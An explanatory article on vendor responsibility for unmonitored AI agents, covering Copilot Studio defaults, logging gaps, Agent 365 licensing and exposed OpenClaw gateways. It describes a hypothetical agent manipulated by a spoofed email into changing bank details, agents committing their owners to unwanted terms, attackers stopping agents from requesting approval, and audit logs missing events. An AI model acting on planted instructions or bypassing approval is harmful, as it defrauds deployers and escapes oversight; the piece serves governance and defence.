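# Vendor responsibility for unmonitored AI agents and the limits of secure defaults

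## What an unmonitored agent is and what its vendor controls

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, files or code. It can send a letter itself, whereas a chatbot can draft one for a person to send. Many products now let an office worker, a programmer or a hobbyist set up an agent in minutes by describing the job in ordinary language. The agent may then run for months with nobody looking at what it does.

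When such an agent deletes the wrong file or makes a promise its owner cannot keep, more than one party could be responsible for the damage. The vendor is the company or open-source project that supplies the product used to build or run the agent. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work. The vendor can point out that the deployer picked the task, the data and the permissions, and the deployer can reply that the vendor chose the product's default behaviour. Deciding how much responsibility the vendor bears starts with establishing what it controls.

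Researchers do not agree on where ordinary software ends and an agent begins. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 widely used products, uses four tests instead of choosing a definition. A product had to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps (in practice, making at least three tool calls without help), be able to change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. Microsoft (2026) also distinguishes assistive agents, which respond to a user's prompts, from autonomous ones, which run with minimal human intervention. This distinction matters for monitoring because the person who prompts an assistive agent usually looks at its output, whereas an autonomous agent's output may go unseen.

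### An agent that answers supplier emails

In a hypothetical case, a purchasing clerk at a factory with 400 staff opens an agent builder such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio. She tells the agent to answer suppliers' questions about orders and keep the order sheet up to date. She connects the purchasing mailbox and the order sheet by signing in with her own account, so the agent can read and change anything in them that she can. She sets it to run whenever a new email arrives. She tests it on two old messages, likes the replies and publishes it.

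A person has been present at every step so far, but nobody is watching at 11.40 that night, when a supplier writes that a shipment of bearings will come two weeks late and asks whether that is acceptable. The email starts the agent. The platform sends the language model the clerk's instructions, a list of the available tools and the text of the email. The model returns a request to look up the order, and the platform runs the lookup and passes back the result. The model then returns requests to change the delivery date in the sheet and to send a reply accepting the delay, and the platform carries out both. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has attacked the system, but the factory has now agreed in writing to a delay that the clerk would have refused, because the production line needs those bearings on Thursday.

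This split between supervised set-up and unsupervised operation is common. Staufer and colleagues found that people configure triggers, actions and guardrails by hand on business platforms. The finished agents then often start on an event such as a new email or a database change, with no human involved in the task itself. They name six products that work this way, including Copilot Studio, Google's Gemini Enterprise and OpenAI's AgentKit.

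An approval prompt, which asks for the user's consent before an agent acts, would have caught the reply about the bearings. Whether one appears can depend on how the agent starts, and the clerk's agent is triggered automatically. Staufer and colleagues found that in Breeze, the agent builder from the business-software company HubSpot, actions require approval by default when a user creates an agent, but automatically triggered agents can run in the background without approval.

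### Who controls which setting

Four parties had a hand in that late-night reply.

| Party | In the example | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | How the model handles instructions, what it refuses, how well it resists instructions hidden in an incoming email |
| Agent-platform vendor | The company that sells the agent builder | Which triggers and tools exist, what a new agent may do at the start, whether approval prompts come switched on, what the log records, how to stop an agent |
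| Deployer | The factory, through its IT department | Who may build and publish agents, which data they may reach, who reads the logs |
| User | The clerk | The instructions, the connected mailbox and sheet, the trigger, any approval step that the platform lets her add or remove |

One party can fill two of these rows. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent, and a hobbyist running an agent at home is both deployer and user. Usually, though, different parties fill them. Almost all the products in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and nine of the 30 let the customer choose between model providers. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform provider and its customer. The provider cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

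The supplier who receives the email has no settings to adjust and may not know that software wrote the reply. For 21 of the 30 products, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the customer.

Unlike the other parties, the platform vendor decides what happens when they do nothing. The clerk never chose how long the platform keeps its logs, and she may not know that it keeps any. But the vendor cannot know about the production line and Thursday. Many vendors respond by making protections optional. Seven of the 13 business products in the index have documented ways for customers to set up guardrails but no documented sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what software can reach. Vendors tend to defend such arrangements as shared responsibility, in which the vendor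 secures the service and the deployer secures its own configuration and use.

### Four things "monitored" can mean

If the factory's IT manager says that the supplier agent is monitored, she could mean any of the following:

1. The factory knows that the agent exists. It stands in a register, with an owner's name beside it.
2. The agent has an identity of its own, separate from the clerk's account, so that an administrator can tell its actions from hers and cut off its access without locking her out.
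3. The platform logs what the agent does.
4. A person or a system reviews what the agent does and can step in to stop it.

Vendors distinguish between some of these in their own material. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a report on agent security, lists a central registry, identity-based access controls, and live dashboards as separate parts of what it calls observability.

Suppose that after the episode with the bearings, the factory's IT department registers the agent, gives it its own account and turns on full logging. Five weeks later, someone emails the factory in a supplier's name, asking it to use a new bank account. The agent follows the instruction and updates the payment details in the order sheet. The log records the change and its exact time, but nobody is assigned to read it, and the factory pays three invoices to a stranger before the real supplier complains.

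The factory can then use the register to find out whom to ask and the log to see exactly what happened, and an administrator can shut the agent out at once through its separate account. These measures help, but only after the money has gone. The agent is registered, has its own identity and is logged, but nobody reviews its actions. An agent whose actions nobody reviews is unmonitored in the sense that matters for the vendor's responsibility, whether or not a log exists.

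Review also has to be fast enough to prevent the harm in question. A weekly look at the log might have caught the new bank details before the first payment, but it would have been too late for the bearings, because the reply went out within minutes. The reviewer also needs a way to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop the agent in 20 of 30 products, but none in four that run autonomously, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Twelve products offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. These findings rest on public documents up to the end of 2025, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, so some products may have undocumented controls.

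A vendor can build the register, the separate identity, the log and the stop button. It can also automate part of the review, for instance by sending an alert whenever an agent changes payment details. But it cannot make the factory employ someone to answer the alert, and much of the disagreement about vendor responsibility is about how far this excuses the vendor.

### Design, defaults and three kinds of responsibility

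A product is secure by design if its makers built it from the start to prevent whole classes of security failure. It is secure by default if it is safe as delivered, so that the user must act to make it less safe. Safe defaults are part of secure design, but users can undo them. If the platform prevents any agent that reads outside email from changing payment details, the clerk cannot enable the bank-account fraud through any setting. This design measure has a drawback, because some firms would like their agents to handle such changes. If the platform instead allows the change but ships with an approval prompt switched on, the default protects the clerk until she tires of the prompts and turns them off. If the prompt ships switched off, even a well-made approval system does little for someone who never opens the settings page.

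"Responsibility" needs the same care, since people use the word for three different duties.

Responsibility for design is the duty to build the product sensibly. Engineers and customers can hold a vendor to it without citing a statute. Responsibility under regulation is a duty set by law and enforced by a public authority. It can bind the vendor before any harm occurs, and any fine the vendor pays does not ordinarily go to the injured party. Responsibility for compensation, which lawyers call liability, is a legal duty to pay for harm. It arises only after harm occurs, and the injured party normally has to bring a claim and prove it.

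A vendor can meet one of these duties and fail another. The vendor of the clerk's platform might comply with every regulation and still owe the factory damages. It might break a logging rule in a year when no customer was harmed. Or it might ship the approval prompt switched off, which is poor design, and owe nobody anything because the country has no rule on such prompts and the contract excludes the factory's claim.

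### How many agents run unwatched

Most of the available numbers come from companies that sell a remedy. The most prominent are from Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing and observing agents. Gravitee put the number of agents at large American and British firms at 3 million, and described 47% of them as "not actively monitored and not secured". The polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 750 people for Gravitee in December 2025, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain. According to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), the respondents were chief information and technology officers, engineering vice-presidents and heads of platform or API management, at banks and firms with 250 or more employees.

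The figure of 3 million agents is an extrapolation from a survey. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) explains that the respondents' firms had a mean of 36.9 agents each, and that Gravitee multiplied this by government estimates of 8,250 British and 77,000 American businesses of that size, which gives about 3.15 million. The estimate holds only if the surveyed firms resemble the rest, and the survey probably over-represents firms that have already adopted agents. Quinn, in *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of ‘Going Rogue’*, reports that 81% of the development teams were past the planning stage. By contrast, only 49% of British businesses with 250 or more employees told the Office for National Statistics in June 2026 that they used AI of any kind. The share was around 37% for American firms of that size, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau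 reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

If the mean of 36.9 applies only to firms that use AI, the total drops to roughly 1.2 million. That figure may be too low. The ONS notes that adoption is much higher in surveys of senior executives, at 78% of firms in the United States and 71% in Britain, and Gravitee's mean may already include some firms with no agents.

Published accounts of the same survey put the share of unmonitored agents at about half, but they disagree on whether it is 47% or 53%. Gravitee called 47% of the agents unmonitored, while Quinn wrote that firms monitor or secure 47% on average, and CSO Online gave the unmonitored share as 53%. Gravitee also wrote of "more than 1.5 million" ungoverned agents, which fits 53% of 3.15 million (about 1.67 million) but not 47% (about 1.48 million). So 47% is more likely the monitored share, and Gravitee's announcement likely swapped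 the labels.

The wording of the question casts more doubt on the figure than the six points do. "Monitored and secured" combines two conditions, and Gravitee's announcements do not include the question as respondents saw it. A technology chief who has logs that nobody reads could honestly have answered either way.

Nokod's *The Invisible Enterprise AI Jungle* (2026) reports, from a survey of 200 chief information security officers, that security teams can see 44% of business-built software. Nokod sells a product that finds and monitors this software. The 44% covers apps, agents and automations together, so the figure for agents alone could be higher or lower, and the announcement does not include the question wording. The figure also depends on security chiefs' estimates of how much software they cannot see. Seeing an agent is only the weakest of the four meanings of "monitored", since a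 team could see every agent and review none of them.

Microsoft measured use of its own products and found that over 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had active agents built with low-code or no-code tools, which require little or no programming. It counted agents made with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder as active if they were in production and had at least one exchange with a user or one autonomous run in the last 28 days of November 2025. A single agent that ran once therefore seems to be enough for a company to be counted. The figure shows how widely such tools have spread, but it doesn't measure how many agents each company runs or who monitors them.

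Microsoft also states that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work. That figure comes from a July and August 2025 survey of 1,725 data security leaders, not of the employees themselves. Microsoft sells Agent 365, a system for registering and governing agents.

Surveys also suggest that many organisations do not treat agents as separate identities or know about all the agents they have, though vendors ran or funded some of this research. Quinn reports that 22% of organisations in the Gravitee study treat agents as independent identities. In a survey by Okta, which sells identity software, one quarter of respondents managed agents through a dedicated access framework, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation, announced that 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about. The security company Zenity funded another of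 the Alliance's surveys on agents and helped write the questions.

There appears to be no independent count of deployed agents. The British statistics have no category for agents, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports AI use in general, at between 17% and 20% of American businesses in the six months to May 2026. The AI Agent Index describes products but does not count running copies.

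Academic researchers have instead counted the traces that agents leave. *Agentic Much?* (2026) covers 128,018 projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and finds files that refer to coding agents in 12% of them. A closer look at the change histories of a sample raises its estimate to between 22% and 29%. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counts 177,436 tools published for agents to use. Over 16 months, tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% of downloads to 65%. Neither study measures monitoring, but the second shows growth in the kind of tool that rewrote the clerk's order sheet, where a mistake takes effect before anyone could read about it in a log.

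## Microsoft Copilot Studio, where office staff build agents

Office staff use Copilot Studio to make agents like the purchasing clerk's supplier agent. It is part of the Power Platform, Microsoft's family of low-code products. Microsoft has changed Copilot Studio's default settings several times since 2024, usually to make them safer. These changes give some idea of which risks a vendor can remove by changing a setting and which stay with the customer.

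### Building an agent and choosing whose permissions it uses

Microsoft calls the person who builds an agent a maker. The maker writes instructions in ordinary language and chooses the documents the agent should use, such as a folder in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. She then adds tools, many of them connectors, ready-made links to services like Outlook or a customer database. During each run, the language model chooses when to use each tool and fills in details such as the recipient of an email, so the maker does not have to specify when each tool should be used. When she likes the results, she publishes the agent to one or more channels, such as Teams (Microsoft's workplace chat program) or a chat window on a public website.

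Every agent belongs to an environment, a container for which the organisation's administrators can set rules. Microsoft says these rules can block risky connectors or limit how many people a maker can share an agent with.

The choice of credentials matters most for security. Suppose a warehouse worker opens an agent the clerk built and asks what the factory pays for bearings. Under user authentication, the agent uses the worker's credentials, so it cannot open the price file for him unless he has the right to open it himself. Under author authentication, the agent uses the clerk's credentials, so he can learn anything she could look up through the same tool. Microsoft says user authentication is the default for connectors and automated workflows.

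Even the safer setting leaves earlier mistakes in file permissions uncorrected. An ITWeb article promoting a Microsoft consultancy gives an example in which someone once gave the whole company access to a SharePoint site that holds salary data. An agent that draws on the site will answer salary questions from anyone in the company, because everyone already has permission to read the files.

User authentication also depends on a person using the agent. When a supplier's email triggers the clerk's agent at 11.40 pm, nobody is chatting with it, and it works through the connections she made with her own account. The safer default therefore protects agents that people chat with much more than it protects autonomous ones.

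### From public bots to a login by default

In August 2024, Michael Bargury presented 15 security problems in Copilot Studio at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Bargury was technology chief of the security company Zenity and a former security architect at Microsoft. In Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024), he described default settings that left many bots open to the public without a login. A maker could also build her own identity into a bot, and if that bot was public, a stranger on the internet could use it with her permissions. In 2021, a permissive default in Power Apps, another Power Platform product, exposed customers' records in a similar way.

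Bargury said he had searched the web and found tens of thousands of open Copilot Studio bots. That is a large number for a product less than nine months old that, by Microsoft's count, 50,000 organisations had used. But Dark Reading gives no figure for how many of the bots could reveal anything private, and a bot may be open for good reason, such as to answer customers' questions about a shop's opening hours. Bargury also said Microsoft had fixed the problems and given administrators new controls, including one that stops makers from creating public bots.

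Microsoft (2025) described "secure by default" as one of its core security principles and announced several changes to Copilot Studio at its Build conference in May 2025. One was built-in protection against instructions hidden in a document or email. Another let administrators require a Microsoft login for every interaction with an agent. The protection works without any action by the customer, but the login requirement helps only if an administrator turns it on.

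By default, a new agent now requires a Microsoft login, uses the credentials of the person talking to it, and is available only to its maker until she shares it. If she removes the login requirement, switches to her own credentials or opens the agent to the whole organisation, a security scan warns her before she publishes. Microsoft says it gives these warnings because makers can change the settings "without knowing the risk". She can still go ahead after the warning, unless an administrator has blocked the option.

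This is an improvement on 2024, but its size is unclear. Microsoft gives no figures on how many makers heed the warning. In February 2026, its security researchers still listed agents that require no login and agents that run on their makers' credentials among the common problems they find at customers. Some of those agents may predate the safe defaults. The defaults may also vary between tools, since Microsoft states in one passage that tools use the user's credentials by default and in another that the maker's credentials are "the default setting of certain tools".

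### Connected Agents

At the same Build conference, Microsoft unveiled a feature called Connected Agents, which lets one agent use the tools and knowledge of another. A company that has built an agent for sending official emails can let its other agents call on it instead of building the same function into each one.

*Connected Agents*, from Zenity Labs, the research arm of Bargury's company, found that Copilot Studio automatically switched on the feature of that name for every new agent. Other agents in the same environment could then use whatever the maker had put into hers. Within Copilot Studio, she could not see which agents had connected to it. Their calls appeared in the calling agent's activity tab but not in her own agent's, where a maker would ordinarily check what her agent had been doing.

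Suppose the clerk creates an agent that sends letters from the purchasing mailbox with her credentials, and she leaves the default settings unchanged. If a colleague in another department connects his own agent to hers, letters can go out in the purchasing department's name without any further action by her, and her activity tab will stay empty.

The finding should be discounted somewhat. In the same article, Zenity recommends its own inventory product as the remedy for the missing view. It also warns makers to treat any agent with the feature on as open to the entire internet, which is the worst case. Underhill (2025) repeats this warning in *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*. An outsider would first need access to the organisation's environment, or someone inside would have to publish a connecting agent without a login. Zenity's account also describes the product as it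 was in 2025.

Still, this is about as clear a case of vendor responsibility as a default can be. Microsoft turned Connected Agents on for everyone, when makers who wanted to share their agents' tools could easily have turned it on themselves. The scan before publishing does little to help, because it warns makers when they change a secure default. Makers who leave Connected Agents on have not changed anything, and Microsoft does not list the feature among the scan's triggers.

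### An identity for each agent

Employees sign in to Microsoft products through Microsoft Entra, and administrators use it to control employees' accounts. An Entra Agent ID is a similar account for an agent.

The sources disagree about when these identities became standard. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Automatically create Entra agent identities for Copilot Studio agents (preview)* still described a preview that an administrator had to turn on for each environment. Microsoft has since said that Copilot Studio began creating identities for all new agents on 18 March 2026. ITWeb and the software consultancy Simform both say this began in May. Simform adds that customers have been unable to opt out since July, but Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* describes an opt-out that is available for now. A gradual roll-out would explain most of these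 differences.

Administrators can use the identity to find the agent, see which connectors it can use and follow its sign-ins. Copilot Studio also records the agent's owner as its sponsor, the person accountable for it. Nobody at the customer, not even an administrator, can issue credentials in the agent's name, which prevents one way of impersonating it.

The identity does less to restrain the agent. Administrators can write access rules for it, such as allowing connections only from certain networks, but Microsoft enforces those rules only when the agent runs in Teams. On other channels, administrators can see the agent's connector permissions but cannot restrict them in this way, though the organisation's general data policies still apply. The list of permissions also leaves out custom connectors and tools attached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking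 agents to outside software. Agents made in Agent Builder, Microsoft's simpler tool, get no such identity.

Older agents are a bigger gap, because publishing one again does not give it an Entra Agent ID. The customer has to build a new agent, copy the configuration across by hand and retire the original. Microsoft advises against doing this for heavily used agents until it offers an automatic route, because the move could break the workflows that depend on them. The agents a business relies on most are therefore likely to be among the last to get the new controls.

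### What the logs record and for how long

Copilot Studio keeps its records in several places. By default, it logs administrative changes, such as publishing an agent or changing its login settings, in Purview, Microsoft's compliance service. It also logs there that a conversation took place and gives a reference number, but leaves out the text. ITWeb notes that an investigator has to fetch the text with a separate tool.

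The text of conversations is usually stored, however. Zenity's *Copilot Studio User-Guide* describes a table in which the platform keeps users' entire conversations. Citing Microsoft's documentation, Zenity adds that in an organisation's default environment any user could read the conversations of any bot. The guide is undated, and Microsoft may have restricted access since, but the example shows that a log of what people typed can itself leak. In May 2025, to protect users' confidentiality, Microsoft gave administrators the option to stop recording transcripts, though an organisation that does so loses evidence it may want later.

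Several kinds of activity leave little or no record. The audit log records no interaction event for conversations with people who have not logged in, so the agents most exposed to strangers are also the hardest to investigate. Some channels are not covered by the logging at all. Makers can connect an agent to Application Insights, a more detailed logging service that can capture conversations, but anyone with editing rights can turn it off.

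According to ITWeb, the organisation chooses how long to keep audit records. Microsoft says Entra keeps sign-in records for 30 days by default. If the factory in the earlier example learns of the false bank details only when the real supplier complains six weeks later, the sign-in records from the day of the fraud will be gone unless someone had arranged to keep them longer.

All of this assumes that the logs work as Microsoft describes. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, created a test agent and changed its settings in ways that should each have produced an audit record. They report in Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) that four kinds of change left no trace, even after 24 hours:

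- altering an agent's login settings
- altering its Application Insights logging
- sharing it with other users
- publishing a new version

An investigator would want all four. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to the public and turned off its detailed log, and the security team would have had no record of either change or of the conversations that followed. Datadog says the gap lasted from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, and does not report that anyone exploited it.

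Datadog reported the fault to Microsoft on 2 September. By 15 September, Microsoft had reproduced it and rated its severity "important". When Datadog tested again in October, all four changes appeared in the log. Datadog had also reported a fifth missing event, but Microsoft replied that this was intended behaviour and corrected its documentation. In November, changes to the login settings and to Application Insights were again missing from the log. Microsoft planned another fix for mid-January 2026, after which one of the two events was logged some of the time. On 2 March, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog still considered it unresolved when it published its account eight days later.

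Microsoft confirmed the original gap, but the evidence that it returned comes only from Datadog's tests, and an intermittent fault is easy to miss or misjudge. Either way, customers could have done very little about it. A factory that had followed all of Microsoft's advice would have had the same gap in its records and no ordinary way to notice, because the records look the same whether an entry is missing or nobody changed anything.

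### Ten common misconfigurations

In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten configuration mistakes that its security researchers repeatedly see in customers' agents. They don't report how often each one occurs. In their opening example, a member of a support team builds a help-desk agent, connects it to an internal database, and decides it doesn't need a login because only colleagues will use it. The researchers write that this agent has more than half of the ten problems, and that security teams rarely get any signal when someone creates an agent like it.

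The right-hand column below shows whether a default could largely prevent each mistake or whether the mistake depends on a choice only the deployer can make. This classification does not come from Microsoft.

| Misconfiguration | What can go wrong | What Copilot Studio offers | What prevention depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maker shares the agent with the whole organisation | People with no need for it can set off its actions | Private at first; warning; optional sharing limits | Default |
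| No login | Anyone with the link can use it | Microsoft login at first; warning; administrators can forbid the option | Default |
| Agent runs on the maker's credentials | Every user gains the maker's access | User's credentials at first; warning | Default |
| Direct web requests over unencrypted or unusual routes | The requests escape the checks built into connectors | Administrators can block them | Default |
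| No instructions | The agent drifts and outsiders can steer it more easily | Built-in filters; advice to makers | Default |
| No active owner | Nobody maintains the agent or answers for it | Inventory; administrators can quarantine the agent | Default |
| Model chooses who receives emails | Internal data can leave the organisation | Optional limits on email; optional approval | Deployer's choice |
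| Dormant agents and connections | Old access stays usable | Inventory | Deployer's choice |
| Passwords or keys written into the agent | Anyone who can read its definition can copy them | Separate secure storage; advice to makers | Deployer's choice |
| Forgotten or unneeded MCP tools | The agent can reach more than its job requires | IT approval of connections; data policies | Deployer's choice |

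Microsoft has already set a safe default for the first three, so the remaining problem is makers who override it. It could go further on the next three. Copilot Studio could refuse unencrypted requests until an administrator allows them. It could refuse to publish an agent whose instructions box is empty, although such a check can't show whether the instructions are any good. It could also pause an agent when its owner's account closes.

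The last four are harder to fix with defaults because the right setting varies from one business to the next. Blocking email to outsiders would prevent many leaks, but it would also stop the clerk's agent from answering suppliers, which is its purpose. An agent that has been idle for 80 days may be abandoned, or it may prepare the quarterly accounts. The platform could still, by default, scan for text that looks like a password or require approval before an agent writes to a new address, but someone at the factory would have to decide which exceptions to allow.

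Microsoft's rules for its own employees suggest that it could ask more of customers by default. Microsoft says its IT department deletes an employee's personal agents when that employee leaves, and requires teams to confirm periodically that they still vouch for theirs. Staff can share an agent from a personal development environment with up to ten people, and an agent bound for the company-wide catalogue needs reviews of security, privacy, accessibility and responsible use of AI. Copilot Studio leaves choices like these to the customer's administrators. A firm of 30 people has no IT department to carry out such reviews, which is a fair reason not to impose the whole scheme on everyone. It is a weaker reason for leaving out the parts that take little effort, such as the sharing limit of ten, because a small firm is the customer least likely to set a limit itself.

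### What comes with the product and what costs extra

The February list came with ready-made searches for finding the ten mistakes. They run in Microsoft Defender, the company's security product. Defender's list of Copilot Studio agents was off by default, and Microsoft told administrators to turn it on in two places. These functions had been free during their public preview, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Agent 365*.

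Since 1 July 2026, Microsoft has required a licence for its governance product Agent 365 before a customer can use Defender to discover Copilot Studio agents, check their configuration or investigate what they did. Customers without the licence lost these functions less than five months after Microsoft had told them to use the same tools to look for misconfigured agents. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes the change as a cost increase.

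| Function | Without Agent 365 | With Agent 365 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding agents | Power Platform Inventory, with owners and usage | Defender's inventory, with checks for risky configurations |
| Identity | An Entra Agent ID for each new agent | Access rules, risk detection and access reviews (some need further Entra licences) |
| Records | Administrative changes and interaction events in Purview | Searches of agents' activity in Defender |
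| Warnings | Security scan before publishing | Alerts about threats while agents run |
| Blocking | Built-in filters against hidden instructions | Defender's real-time protection, subject to the uncertainty below |

Microsoft contradicts itself on real-time protection, which inspects an agent's actions as they happen and can block them. It lists this among the functions that customers without a licence would lose, but also says that the Copilot Studio version stays unchanged for existing users. The switch also affected customers who were already paying. Any Agent 365 rule they had set to block suspicious actions stopped working on 1 July, until an administrator recreated it in a new settings page. An administrator who missed the notice would have lost that protection without changing any settings.

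Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month. Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* explains that each licence belongs to a person and covers all the agents that act on that person's behalf. The factory with 400 staff would pay $72,000 a year at list price to license everyone, though it could pay less by licensing only some of them. Topedia's *New licensing prerequisites for Agent 365* reports that, since June 2026, enterprise customers must already have Microsoft 365 E5, one of the more expensive plans, and small and medium-sized businesses must already have Business Premium.

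The alternative is Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle that includes E5, Agent 365 and the Copilot assistant. At the $99 per user per month reported in *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month* (Foley, 2026), it would cost $475,200 a year for the same 400 people. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert lists discounts of 10% to 15% on the bundle until the end of 2026.

Microsoft can reasonably charge for some of this, because analysing agents' behaviour around the clock costs money and software companies often charge for features that were free in preview. Administrators can find ownerless agents in the Power Platform Inventory and forbid public ones without buying anything. But they mostly have to check for problems themselves unless they pay for the tools that send alerts. Small firms with no security staff would benefit most from alerts, and they may also be the least willing to pay for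 them. Microsoft faced much the same complaint when it charged extra for security logs in its cloud services.

### Microsoft's case for a human sponsor

Microsoft's public position is that agents should have safe defaults and that customers must make a person accountable for each one. Its 2026 Digital Defense Report, an annual assessment of security threats, covers the year to June 2026 and discusses companies' own agents at length. On the report's introductory web page, Microsoft (2026) calls identity the "primary control plane for defense" for agents as well as people. The law-news site Mondaq quotes the report's rule on accountability: "No environment should ever have an agent without a human to answer for it."

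The report recommends giving every agent its own identity that records its creator, purpose and sponsor. It also recommends narrow access that expires, with automated reviews to check whether the agent still needs it. These measures address a problem that Copilot Studio makes easy to create, in which a worker builds an agent in an afternoon and the agent keeps its access after the need for it has ended.

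In February, Microsoft recommended human approval for high-risk operations. The report now calls heavy reliance on such review "a systemic risk", because the agent often decides when to request approval, and an attacker who can manipulate the agent can stop it from doing so. The two positions are compatible if the platform, not the model, decides when a prompt appears. If Copilot Studio required approval for every change to payment details, a malicious email could not make the agent skip that step. Only the vendor can build this requirement into the platform, even if the deployer has to choose which actions need approval.

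Mondaq's commentary raises a different problem. The person named in a register may have no power to act. An organisation often knows who built an agent, who asked for it and who administers it, but these may be three different people. A sponsor can answer for an agent only if she can see what it does and has the authority to suspend it. Copilot Studio fills in the sponsor's name automatically, so the clerk named as sponsor of the supplier agent may never have heard the term.

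The rule also conflicts with what happens when she changes jobs. Once the factory deletes her account, a shared agent has no owner until an administrator assigns one, as ITWeb points out, and Microsoft warns that such agents can keep running and accessing data in the meantime. Microsoft could enforce the rule by pausing an agent when its last sponsor leaves. This would stop order confirmations for some customers who had forgotten they relied on an agent for them, so a warning and a few weeks' grace would be sensible. Microsoft cannot supply the successor, who has to know enough about purchasing to see that accepting a two-week delay on bearings was a mistake.

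## OpenClaw and the agents left open to the internet

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computer or on a server they rent. Each user decides where to install it and when to update it, whereas Microsoft runs Copilot Studio itself and can change it for every customer at once. In early 2026, companies that scan the internet found tens of thousands of copies of OpenClaw that strangers could reach. The companies disagreed about how many there were and whether OpenClaw's default settings were to blame.

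### What OpenClaw can do

OpenClaw's core is the gateway, a program that runs continuously. It receives messages from apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, passes them to a language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The owner manages it through a control panel, which is a web page. For example, if a piano teacher connects OpenClaw to her WhatsApp account and calendar, and a parent asks to move a lesson, the agent can find a free slot, change the calendar and reply while she is at dinner.

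According to OpenClaw's security guidance of May 2026, the agent may by default run commands on its owner's computer without an approval prompt. The project calls this "intentional UX" (user experience) and does not consider it a vulnerability in itself, because it assumes one trusted person is giving orders to her own machine. OpenClaw can also run scheduled jobs with nobody present. It saves transcripts of its sessions on the same computer, but nobody reviews them unless the owner does.

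Anyone who takes over the gateway gets the same powers. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* lists stored passwords and access keys, the owner's files and logged-in browser sessions among the things an intruder could reach. The intruder could also send messages in the owner's name.

The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the agent's public launch to November 2025 and attributes its rapid growth to what it could do on its own. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines, reports that the number of copies Censys could see rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week at the end of January 2026. Publicity probably helped. Peter Steinberger, the Austrian developer who created the assistant, had called it Clawdbot, but after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns, it became Moltbot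 on 27 January and OpenClaw by the end of the week. Moltbook, a social network on which such agents post to one another, also opened on 27 January.

Many people now contribute to the code. OpenClaw's *Changelog*, the project's list of what changed in each version, credits dozens of contributors for version 2026.1.29 alone. (The version numbers are dates, in this case 29 January 2026.)

### The dispute about the default

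If the gateway listens for connections only locally, nothing outside the machine can connect to it directly, but if it listens on all network interfaces, any computer that can send traffic to the machine can try to connect.

Sources disagree about OpenClaw's default network setting, which affects who is to blame for the exposed instances. Censys wrote that OpenClaw listened locally by default. Techzine, reporting research by the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard, wrote that it listened on all interfaces, including the public internet, and HEAL Security made the same claim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* said the SecurityScorecard research found "widespread misconfiguration", which suggests that users were at fault, whereas Techzine pointed to the project's choice of default.

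The project's documentation supports Censys's account, except on containers. A container, such as one made with Docker, packages a program with everything it needs and runs it separately from the rest of the machine. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway listens only locally on an ordinary computer, but on all interfaces if the user has not chosen a setting and the gateway detects that it is in a container. OpenClaw's *Security* calls such exceptions "deliberate and documented".

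This exception exists for a practical reason, which is that a program in a container receives connections from the rest of its owner's computer as outside traffic. OpenClaw's *Configuration* explains that with Docker's usual networking, even the owner can't reach a gateway that listens only locally. The project's Docker installation script therefore selects the wider setting, according to OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage*. Some hosting companies select it too. E2B, which supplies temporary machines for running agents, does so in its quick-start guide.

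| Installation route | Where the gateway listens | Who chose this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary installation on a laptop or server | Only on the machine itself | The project |
| Container, with the setting left out | All interfaces | The project |
| The project's Docker script | All interfaces | The project |
| Machine at the hosting company Fly.io, since a test release of May 2026 | All interfaces | The project |
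| E2B's quick start | All interfaces | E2B |

The documentation describes the current product, which may differ from what people installed in January. But the changelog lists no change to the default listening address between versions 2026.1.23 and 2026.2.6, and Censys described the default as local at the time. The claim that OpenClaw listened on all interfaces by default was therefore most likely wrong for ordinary installations. It may have been right for containers, which could be what SecurityScorecard examined. Even then, a container that listens on all interfaces can't be reached from the internet unless someone also opens a route to it from outside.

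The exposed copies also suggest that the default listening address was not the main cause. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, reports that only 47% of them used OpenClaw's default port, or numbered entry point. Another 49% used the two standard ports for websites, which the gateway does not use unless someone arranges it. Whatever the default listening address, those copies could not have been exposed without a further decision by the user or the hosting company.

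### From a laptop to a rented server

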